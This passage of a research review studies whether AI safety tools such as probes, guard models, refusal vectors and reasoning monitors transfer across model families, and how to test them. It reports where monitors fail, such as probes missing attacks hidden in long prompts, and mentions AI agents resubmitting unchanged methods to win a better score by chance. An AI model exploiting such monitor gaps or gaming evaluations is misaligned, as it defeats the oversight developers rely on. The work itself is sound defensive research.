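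Model family is a rough substitute for measured similarity. Mohammad and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 within families and 0.54 to 0.62 between families of open models. These ranges overlap heavily, and the figures have other problems. *The Model's Tell* reports strong transfer within families, but Armstrong and colleagues found no difference between transfer within and between families for refusal vectors once they had fitted the map on suitable texts.

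### Coherent behaviors

Some behaviors may be hard to steer or detect in any model. If "sycophancy" covers several unrelated habits, a single direction will capture it poorly in every model. Changing the model would then matter less than choosing a narrower behavior.

The main support is the agreement Tan and colleagues found between Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Braun linked distinct clusters to reliable steering, which suggests a mechanism. Both results come from too few models to show that the pattern holds generally.

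*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* translated vectors that make a model answer in a given language from one model to another. The translated vectors worked for some languages and not others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Common languages may have clearer representations because models see more of them in training, but the translation between models could also be more accurate for those languages.

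A behavior can also be more coherent in one model than in another, as Ying and colleagues showed by comparing base and chat models. A behavior that forms one cluster in the development model may therefore form two in the target model.

For probes, a more useful predictor is whether the correct label depends on the model. Mean-difference probes moved to another model kept 94 to 99.5 percent of their above-chance performance on properties of the prompt, but only about 75 percent on sycophancy, where the label does depend on the model. This comparison is more direct than the evidence on coherence, but sycophancy is the only model-dependent behavior it covers.

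### What has not predicted transfer

In Helm and colleagues' study, transfer was no better between models from the same provider when measured with the keyword judge. Results can also differ between closely related models, as they did for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano with the detection instruction in *AEGIS*.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for architectural differences that might explain why steering methods work on some models but not others. They compared the number of layers, attention heads and key-value heads (which let attention heads share some of their computation), as well as activation width, vocabulary size, attention type, activation function and context length. None showed a clear pattern. The closest to an exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose odd early predictions may result from its training to imitate a larger model.

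The models in that comparison also differed in training data and optimization, which could hide a real effect of architecture. Researchers would need to train models that differ in only one feature to isolate its effect. Size may matter for some methods, since task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

Alpman and Altun found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well a probe transferred and the share of its weight in directions covered by the sentences used to fit the map. This ruled out their expected explanation for why some probes transfer badly, which was that those probes put weight on directions missing from the sentences. Removing that weight improved truthfulness probes but made probes for unsafe prompts and math problems worse.

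### Transfer by type of tool

None of the studies cited here compares all types of tool on the same models. The table combines tests that used different models, tasks and measures, so its rows don't rank the tools. The last column is a judgment of how likely each result is to hold on other models, based on the number of models tested and the quality of the controls.

| Tool | What moves | What to retune | Strongest evidence | Confidence |
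|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safety prompt | The text | Wording | Pan and colleagues: one prompt protected seven models, but the instructions that mattered differed | Moderate |
| Example refusal | The text | Choice of example | Helm and colleagues: examples helped across 51 targets, with many needless refusals | High for the benefit, moderate for the role of similarity |
| Optimized prompt | The text | Often the whole string | Mo and colleagues: prefixes helped on all four models, but each model did best with its own | Moderate |
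| Safety training | The recipe | Layers, strength, number of steps | Muhamed and colleagues: the same defenses ranged from near-perfect to useless across six families | High that results vary, low on how much better tuning would help |
| DoLa | The recipe | Retuning rarely helps | Da Silva and colleagues: little or no gain on most of ten models | High |
| Function vector | The recipe | Layer, strength, number of heads | Da Silva and colleagues: a wide search more than doubled the success rate across up to 36 models | High |
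| Refusal vector | The recipe, or the vector through a map | Layer, strength | Armstrong and colleagues: the recipe worked on ten of 11 models | High |
| Probe for a property of the prompt | The recipe, or the weights through a map | Threshold | Alpman and Altun: little loss across 30 ordered pairs of models | High for models of similar size |
| Lie detector | The recipe | Layer, threshold | Al Zami and colleagues: the same detector did well on two of four models and failed on one | Low |
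| Guard model | The trained model | Threshold | Liu and colleagues: scores varied widely across ten response models | Moderate that scores vary, low on the cause |
| Monitor of reasoning | The trained model | Threshold | Yan and colleagues: seven of eight scores held up on two new models | Low to moderate |

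## How many models does a test of transfer need?

To show that a tool works on most model families, a developer needs to test it on at least five and see it succeed on all of them. To show that it works on at least 95 percent of families, the developer needs 59 successes and no failures. Both figures assume that the families are independent and randomly drawn. Real families are not, so the same number of successes usually provides weaker evidence.

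### Why more prompts don't help

For a claim about models in general, each model is one observation. Testing a tool on one model with ten thousand prompts can show very precisely how well it works on that model, but gives no information about how much its performance differs between models.

Suppose a defense's effect varies between models with a standard deviation of σ_b, and results on a single model vary between prompts with a standard deviation of σ_w. If a developer tests k models with n fresh prompts each, the standard error of the average effect is:

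SE = √(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn))

If σ_b is 10 percentage points and σ_w is 50, testing one model on 100 prompts gives a standard error of 11.2 points. With 10,000 prompts on the same model, it is still 10.0. With 100 prompts on each of ten models, it is 3.5, using a tenth as many prompts in total. If every model gets the same prompts, which is common, an unlucky choice of prompts affects all the results, and adding models can't remove that error.

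The same formula gives the best way to split a budget between models and prompts. If adding a model uses as much of the budget as running r prompts, the best number of prompts per model is (σ_w/σ_b)√r. In the example, that is 100 prompts when r is 400, and 500 for a safety training method whose training run uses as much of the budget as 10,000 prompts.

A team that will only use one model doesn't need its safety tool to work on others, so it can spend its whole budget on prompts for that model.

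### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists first met this problem in experiments that used words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Two experimenters want to know whether people do a task better with nouns than with verbs, and each picks a different set of words. Both want to draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs, but each has tested only one set. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because an unusually easy noun would be easy for them too. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

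*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for differences between people or between words, but not both, could give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At that rate, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5 percent would have an actual rate of at least 50 percent.

Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument to tasks, research sites and anything else that researchers generalize over. He treats a factor as random if researchers could vary it when repeating the study and still be asking the same question. By this rule, the model is a random factor in a study of whether a defense protects language models, because replacing Llama with Qwen would not change the question.

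Researchers have applied the argument to benchmark questions as well as to models. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by changing the names and numbers in 100 math problems, had shown consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and treated the problems as a sample. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. All the models had faced variants of the same 100 problems, so the agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked.

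Some studies also treat models as a sample. *DEPART* (2026) does this when comparing seven models across 54 languages. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does it to check results from six models, but its estimates of the differences between models still apply only to those six. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) counts 320 calls to two models as 16 independent observations. It states that "Two model snapshots is two" and so draws no conclusion about models in general.

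### What a run of successes shows

If a tool works on a share p of all families, it will succeed on k independently drawn families with probability p^k. The 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which an unbroken run of successes would have had only a 5 percent chance:

p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a tool succeeds on the only held-out model family it is tested on, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate across families is only 5 percent. The bound rises to 37 percent with three successes out of three, 55 percent with five out of five and 74 percent with ten out of ten. Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. A tool that fails on one family in five would pass a test on three families 51 percent of the time.

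Pan and colleagues' safety prompt helped on all seven models they tried, so its bound would be 65 percent if those models were independent draws. When a tool fails on some models, the binomial distribution gives the equivalent bound. Refusal vectors worked on ten of 11 models, which gives 64 percent, compared with 76 percent if they had worked on all 11. The 64 percent figure is too generous because the 11 models came from only five families.

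The calculation requires a definition of success, such as cutting the attack success rate by at least half. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results can count a near miss as a success, which makes the bound invalid.

### What to expect on the next model

Counting successes ignores how much a tool helps or hurts. In the DoLa retest by Da Silva and colleagues, the tool changed TruthfulQA scores by +6 percentage points for Llama 1 7B, +3 for Pythia, −2 and −5 for the two Qwen 2 models, −3 for Llama 2 70B, and 0 for the other five models.

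For n models with an average gain of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, two different intervals are useful:

- **Confidence interval for the mean:** x̄ ± t · s/√n
- **Prediction interval for a new model:** x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t depends on n and is 2.26 for ten models. The confidence interval is a range for the average gain over all models. The prediction interval is a range for the gain on one more model, which is usually what a developer about to adopt the tool wants to know.

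| Data | Mean gain | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | −0.1 | 3.0 | −2.3 to +2.1 | −7.3 to +7.1 |
| Seven family averages | +0.6 | 3.1 | −2.3 to +3.4 | −7.5 to +8.6 |
| Nine models, without Llama 1 | −0.8 | 2.3 | −2.5 to +1.0 | −6.3 to +4.8 |

DoLa's average effect is close to zero, and the confidence interval around it is fairly narrow. But on a new model, DoLa could plausibly raise or lower the score by 7 points. Testing more models would keep narrowing the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would never shrink much below two standard deviations on each side, because the effect truly varies from model to model.

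The last row is the fairest test of transfer, because DoLa was developed on the Llama 1 family. Llama 1's gain of 6 points lies outside the range predicted from the other nine models. A developer who had seen results only for Llama 1 would have expected other models to show a gain that is unusual among them.

The intervals are rough for three reasons. The published scores are rounded to whole points, so each gain could be off by up to a point. Each gain is the best over many settings, which favors DoLa. The formulas assume a bell-shaped distribution, but half the gains are zero and one is much larger than the rest.

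A cruder method does not assume a shape for the distribution. If the models are interchangeable draws, a new model's gain will fall within the range of the n observed gains with probability at least (n − 1)/(n + 1). For the ten models, this gives an 82 percent chance of a gain between −5 and +6. Reaching 95 percent would take 39 models.

The table below shows how quickly the prediction interval narrows as models are added. The last column gives the distance from the mean to either end of the interval, in standard deviations.

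| Independent models or families | Lower bound if all succeed (%) | Half-width of prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 37 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 55 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 74 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 86 | 2.1 |
| 59 | 95 | 2.0 |

The prediction interval narrows most when a test goes from two models to five, and it narrows little beyond ten. Ruling out rare failures takes far more models.

### How independent are model families?

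Two model families from different developers can still have a lot in common. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that developers train on similar collections of web text, and that newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) says that most open models are built from other models, often with incomplete documentation. Ritch's method finds such links by comparing parameters, and it identified several models whose stated parent may be wrong. It can't detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs without copying its parameters.

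If any two of N models have results that correlate at ρ, the models carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to a tool that succeeds on ten out of ten models. Putting N_eff into the formula for the lower bound is only an approximation, but it shows how quickly the evidence weakens.

| Correlation between models | Effective number of models | Lower bound on success rate (%) |
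|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 15 |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for safety tools, but several studies have measured it for wrong answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that can't be looked up exactly. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

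Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by 7 on a larger one. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. Averaging results within families, as in the DoLa example, therefore removes only part of the dependence between models.

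Whether a tool works may be less correlated across models than wrong answers are. Models can agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading, and a misleading question has no obvious equivalent when a developer applies a defense. Circuit breakers gave perfect protection on one model family and almost none on another, which also suggests that families can differ a great deal. If a tool works on every model tested, the result is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the tool is general or that the tested models are alike.

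Similarity among today's models matters less if the tool will be used only on models like them. A trait that all current models share will also help the tool on any new model that has it, but the tool may fail on a future model with a different design or training method. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would count as a representative sample of language models, which no formula can settle. The ten models in the DoLa example all date from 2023 or 2024, so the prediction interval is a better guide to another model from that period than to one released in 2027.

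### When a few well-chosen models beat many arbitrary ones

A large test can provide little information if most of its models are closely related. Suppose results within a family correlate at 0.6 and different families are independent. Forty models split evenly between two families then provide as much information as 40/(1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 3.2, independent models. Six models from six different families would provide more information, with less than a sixth as many models to test.

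A developer can also choose models by how they behave, as Helm and colleagues did with their three representatives. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides some support for this, though it studied a different problem. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models produce text and used the results to choose groups of five. When the groups voted on benchmark questions, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They didn't test safety tools, so differences in how models produce text may not be the differences that matter for a probe or a training method.

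One model can be enough to disprove a general claim about a tool if the developer picks a model where the tool's assumptions look doubtful. Sometimes that model can come from the same family as the development model. Trott compared versions of the small Pythia models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Attention heads that attend to the previous word emerged at similar points in training, but their positions varied between versions. A tool that depends on heads at fixed positions could therefore fail on a near-copy of its development model, and a developer could check this with little effort before testing other families.

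The lower bound and the prediction interval both assume that models are drawn at random, so handpicking models makes both less reliable. The results will understate how often the tool works if a developer picks models on which it is likely to fail, and overstate it if the developer picks easy ones. As a compromise, the developer can divide the available models into groups that matter for the tool, such as those with and without written reasoning, and draw at random within each group. A test with two or three models per group can reveal a large difference between groups, but it provides little information about rare failures within them.

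## Which development practices guard against overfitting to one model?

The best safeguard is a final test on model families that were not used to build the tool, with a rule set beforehand for adjusting the tool to each new model. Comparing the tool with simple baselines before that test exposes some false successes. Training the tool on several models and registering predictions in advance probably help too, but there is less evidence for them.

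### Splitting models into three groups

Developers already divide their data into sets for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. They can divide models in the same way. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a precedent from medical data, in which researchers reserve one environment solely for choosing settings. For a safety tool, the steps are:

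1. Group the available models by family. Models that developers built from one another, or trained on one another's outputs, belong together.
2. Assign whole families to development, validation and held-out groups. With ten families, a team might use three for development and two for validation, and draw the other five at random to hold out.
3. Design and tune the tool freely on the development families.
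4. Compare a few finished candidates on the validation families and keep one.
5. Write down the recipe, the rule for choosing settings on a new model, a simple baseline and the definition of success. A stranger should be able to follow the rule, for example "try the layers at 40, 50 and 60 percent of the model's depth and keep the one with the highest AUROC on 200 labeled texts".
6. Open the held-out group once. On each model, measure performance without the tool, with the baseline, with the tool at its old settings and with the tool after retuning by the rule. Use different prompts for retuning and testing.
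7. Report every model, including those on which the tool failed or damaged normal behavior.

Keeping each model family entirely in either the development set or the test set prevents a tool tuned on Llama-3-8B from getting its final test on a close relative such as Llama-3-70B. Reporting results at both the original and the retuned settings separates the tuning gap from the method gap. Users with no labeled data for their own model need the result at the original settings, while those who can retune need the result at the retuned settings.

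A held-out model family gives a valid test only once. If a team sees the tool fail on Gemma, repairs it and tests it on Gemma again, Gemma has become a development model, and the team needs another family for its final test.

### Leave-one-family-out testing

Many teams can't reserve five model families for a single test. Leave-one-family-out testing gets more test results from a small number of families. The developer holds out one family, chooses the settings on the others, tests on the held-out family, and repeats this until every family has been held out once.

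The invented figures below show how many percentage points a defense takes off the attack success rate on four families at three strengths.

| Strength | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 28 | 10 | 26 |
| Strong | 45 | 20 | 5 | 12 |

A developer who works only on family A picks the strong setting and reports a cut of 45 points, but that setting averages only 12 points on the other three families. With A left out, the medium setting has the best average on B, C and D, and it gives 30 points on A. The medium setting also has the best average when B or C is left out, and it gives 28 points on B and 10 on C. With D left out, the strong setting has the best average because of its large effect on A, but it gives only 12 points on D. The four held-out results average 20 points, which is a fair estimate for a new family.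 Choosing the best setting for each family in hindsight would average 29 points.

For a tool that developers rebuild on each model, such as a steering vector, this takes one run per setting and family, and the rest can be calculated from the table. A guard model or monitor that learns from several families at once takes more work, because it must be retrained each time a family is set aside. To keep the test family out of both training and the choice of settings, a developer with d families needs d(d − 1)/2 runs that omit two families and d runs that omit one, for a total of d(d + 1)/2 per setting. That is 10 runs for four families and 21 for six.

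The same count applies in image classification, where the groups are called domains. Four image collections with four domains each and one with six need 61 runs, as *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) reports for its own test on five collections. According to the paper, researchers rarely run this test because it takes so many experiments.

Leave-one-family-out testing also guards against overfitting only in the choices that the developer makes again in each round, without the held-out family. If someone designed the method while looking at all four model families, the design may suit those four better than others, and retuning the settings with each family held out will not reveal this.

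### How the choice of settings can decide the result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine training algorithms on seven image collections. Each algorithm learned from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and then had to classify images from a new one. They compared three ways to choose settings:

- **Training domains:** keep the settings that do best on spare images from the domains used for training.
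- **Leave one domain out:** keep the settings that do best on average when each training domain takes a turn as the test.
- **Test domain:** keep the settings that do best on spare images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, because it uses data that a real user wouldn't have.

Colored MNIST is a collection of digits in which the link between color and label changes from domain to domain. On this dataset, the ranking depended on the rule. The table shows accuracy in percent for plain training, which pools all the data, and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every domain.

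| Rule for choosing settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

A researcher who tuned on the test domain would report that IRM wins by almost 12 points. Under the other two rules for choosing settings, IRM ties or leads by about 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without such a rule, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should supply it.

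The comparison with safety tools isn't exact, because a team that deploys a defense usually has the target model and can label some prompts for it, so tuning on the target is often legitimate. The danger is in comparing a defense tuned on the target with a rival that wasn't, or in quoting the retuned score to users who can't retune.

In these experiments, picking settings by leaving one domain out worked less well than picking them with spare images from the training domains. Plain training averaged 63.8 percent with the first method and 67.0 percent with the second. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, the averages are 68.7 and 69.5 percent. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so each trial run had a single domain to learn from, which may explain the poor choices. A safety team with three model families could have the same problem.

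### What a second family can reveal

Results from a single model family can be badly misleading, as an example from outside safety shows. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2, rewards unrelated to the right answer often produced no gain.

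Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the Qwen model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to reason in computer code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training with spurious rewards. They trace the rise to clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model and favors behaviors that are already common. If answers with code are right more often, using code more often raises the score regardless of what the rewards are based on.

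*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards reliably improved the Qwen model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the model could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The review also cites work that found gains on some models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to act as a training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gain, comparing the starting scores in a group of papers that includes *Spurious Rewards* with official or standardized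 results.

Whichever explanation is right, someone testing a new reward method only on Qwen could have credited the method with a gain that random rewards also produce. Testing a second model family would have exposed the mistake, as would a random-reward baseline on Qwen. The gain also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a later math competition, so a newer test would have exposed the mistake, while more problems from the MATH-500 collection would not.

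Testing on a new benchmark can reveal memorized answers, but not reliance on a quirk of the model that helps on every benchmark. DoLa raised Llama 1's scores on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR, so a developer who tuned it on one and held out the other would have confirmed the gain without learning whether it extended to Llama 2. Testing on new models doesn't replace testing on new data either. Al Zami and colleagues' combined lie detector outperformed a conventional probe on all four models in one benchmark, but did worse than the probe on the lies in a competition.

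### Recalibrating on each new model

The clearest evidence for recalibrating after a model update comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of benign prompts, then kept both fixed while they replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

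AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so the damage came from scores moving relative to the threshold. If benign scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a threshold τ is:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. At a rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and the rate rises to 15 percent. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, the rate rises to 6 percent.

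Eight of the ten large rises occurred in the first nine comparisons. The other nine comparisons involved different kinds of updates and a different prompt format, so Shire and Kim can't tell which difference mattered.

A team can detect a change in a safety tool's false-positive rate after a model update without any harmful prompts. Shire and Kim ran the stored benign prompts through the new model and estimated the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Across the layers they examined in the first set of updates, this check flagged 92 percent of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90 percent of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2 percent of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A general test for any change in the scores flagged more of these cases than the first check, but it passed only 54 percent of the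 others.

Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A more elaborate repair, which maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's, did worse. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 with a rotation. Almost all of the loss in these updates came from a mistuned threshold. Resetting the threshold controls only the false-positive rate, though. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires labeled harmful prompts.

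Automatic rules have worked less well for settings other than thresholds. Muhamed and colleagues used a rule based on relative depth to place circuit breakers, and the defense still failed on two of six model families. Removing the setting may be safer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes that need no choice of layer with probes that use the layer that worked best on the original model. The probes with a tuned layer had no consistent advantage on other models.

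### Baselines, preregistration and training on several models

Comparing a tool with a simple baseline shows how much of its success comes from its distinctive component. For example, the reminder baseline beat RPO's optimized suffix on three diffusion models. For probes, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) calls for a comparison with a classifier that reads only the text, on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the label.

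A poorly tuned baseline makes a new method's advantage look larger than it is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested several probe designs on Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, although other researchers had reached 0.944 with logistic regression on the same model and tasks. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Their best designs reached about 0.975, which is 0.16 above their own linear probe but only 0.03 above the other researchers' logistic regression.

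Preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before seeing the results, prevents them from redefining success afterward, though it doesn't make a tool transfer better. Two teams reported failed predictions that they could easily have left out. Shire and Kim list all 137 entries in their registry, including the failures. They had predicted that both kinds of map would leave the false-positive rate off target in at least six of nine cases in each set of updates. This held in every set for one map but in only one set in three for the other, a rotation, which worked better than they expected. Mohammad and colleagues predicted that changes in wording, model and the like would cause their detectors to contradict themselves in over 25 percent of cases, but found 5 to 7 percent once they had separated out random variation.

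No study cited here compares preregistered tools with others, so the case for preregistration rests more on reasoning than on measured benefits. Preregistration also doesn't rule out lucky results. In Chen and colleagues' study, the AI agents had to freeze each method's description before seeing its score, but a few still resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping for a better score by chance.

Direct evidence for training on several models comes from monitors and translated probes, where adding a second model family recovered part of the lost performance. But developers probably don't need special algorithms to benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms that learned from several domains. Eight of them added techniques for finding what the domains have in common, but none beat simple pooling by more than one point on average. The two such techniques in Mohammad and colleagues' detector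 also added little over repeated runs of a simpler one. Varied training data doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on new models either, as WildGuard's poor results on newer commercial models showed.

### What two AI companies rebuild and recheck

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that the company later deployed in Gemini products. To avoid overfitting to their data, they chose thresholds on prompts unlike those in the final test. For ordinary harmless traffic, for example, they set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and tested on coding prompts. This is little evidence of how well the probes would work on other models, because the main experiments all used activations from one model.

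In a small transfer test in the same study, Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions for detecting attacks. Flash missed 6 percent of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, Pro missed 13 percent and Flash-Lite missed 55 percent. A company that switched its monitor to a cheaper model from the same family but kept the instructions could lose most of its protection against such attacks.

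Anthropic's classifier system combines parts it can reuse for a new model with parts it has to rebuild. In the original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), separate language models screen the protected model's inputs and outputs. These screening models are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Neither the list nor the examples depend on the protected model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a linear probe that reads those activations. The paper studies the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production version uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the conversation.

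Cunningham and colleagues then checked the complete system on the model it was meant to protect. They ran it on real traffic for a month to measure how often it would refuse, which was 0.05 percent of queries. People also spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it. The paper compares four systems, but they protected three different models:

| System | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 100,000 attempts |
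|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rate fell as the classifiers improved, but the protected models also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model hardly matters when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That is plausible, but running the same classifiers on both models would test it directly. With so few vulnerabilities, the differences among the last three rates could also be due to chance.

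Both papers describe careful tests of a tool on the model it protects. Neither paper's main text reports how well an unchanged probe or classifier performs after the company replaces that model, or how much performance a rebuilt one loses before retuning. Outsiders would need those figures to judge whether the methods transfer.

### When a tool may fit only one model

A company that protects one model has good reason to tune its tools to that model, since it gains nothing from settings that also work on other models. Such settings can make the tool worse, as with Alpman and Altun's truthfulness probes, where the most portable version scored below the tuned one on the original model.

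Tools that fit one model can also need very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway, which is also why it can't run on any other model. On a set of jailbreaks, the probe for Claude Sonnet 4 performed nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, which uses much more compute, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

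This argument holds until the company updates the model. Even an update meant to improve safety can change how a probe performs. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments, safety-oriented training changed the probe's false-positive rate more than the same amount of general training did. The method for building the probe has to transfer to the new model. A company can rebuild a probe quickly if it has kept the labeled texts, a set of benign prompts and a written rule for choosing the settings. If the original developers chose the layer by intuition and left no record, later developers have to repeat the search.

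Outside users who apply a published defense to their own model can't know which settings reflect a quirk of the original model. They would have a better idea of what to expect if the developers reported results at the default settings on several held-out model families.

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. Fresh prompts and a sound judge are enough to show that a method cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B by 35 points, but the claim that it protects language models needs a test on held-out model families. A team that can't run that test can limit its claim by naming the model in the title or abstract.

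### Cost and the limits of small open models

For text-based tools, a held-out test costs very little. At the average price per call in Helm and colleagues' experiment, running 500 prompts on five held-out models under the protocol's four conditions would cost about $7, plus the cost of the retuning calls. Longer answers or more expensive models would raise the cost, but it would stay small for most teams.

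Safety training takes far more compute time. Running it once at the old settings and ten times for retuning on each of five models requires 55 runs. At the speeds Muhamed and colleagues report, that is about 55 hours for circuit breakers and 825 hours for LAT. Limiting retuning to three runs per model would cut the total to 20 runs, at the risk of mistaking a gap caused by insufficient tuning for one caused by the method itself.

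Teams can save some of this effort by first checking which models have the problem the tool is meant to fix. Helm and colleagues predicted how susceptible a new model was to jailbreaks by comparing its responses with stored responses from models they had already tested. With ten prompts, they could pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models fairly well (an average precision of 0.84, where guessing would give about 0.25). A team could use such a screen to avoid training runs on models that already refuse nearly everything, as long as it sets the rule for excluding models in advance.

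Most outside researchers test on small open models because they can afford them and can read their activations. Success on a small model can carry over to a large one. In *Relative Representations*, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored an AUROC of 0.948 on a test based on exam questions, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one did little better than chance, but a probe trained on the smaller model scored only 0.682, so the failure reflects the small model more than the probe. A tool that fails on a very small model has not necessarily overfitted to a large one.

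Tests on small models can also miss failures. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemma 2 9B with ordinary classification datasets, and a standard attention probe (one that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily) was among the best designs. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same design missed 88 percent of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. The data differed as well as the model, but an outside team that relied on the open model and its usual datasets would have chosen a probe with a serious weakness. At least one held-out model should therefore be as large as the models the tool will be used on, and the test should include prompts as long as the ones those models will receive.
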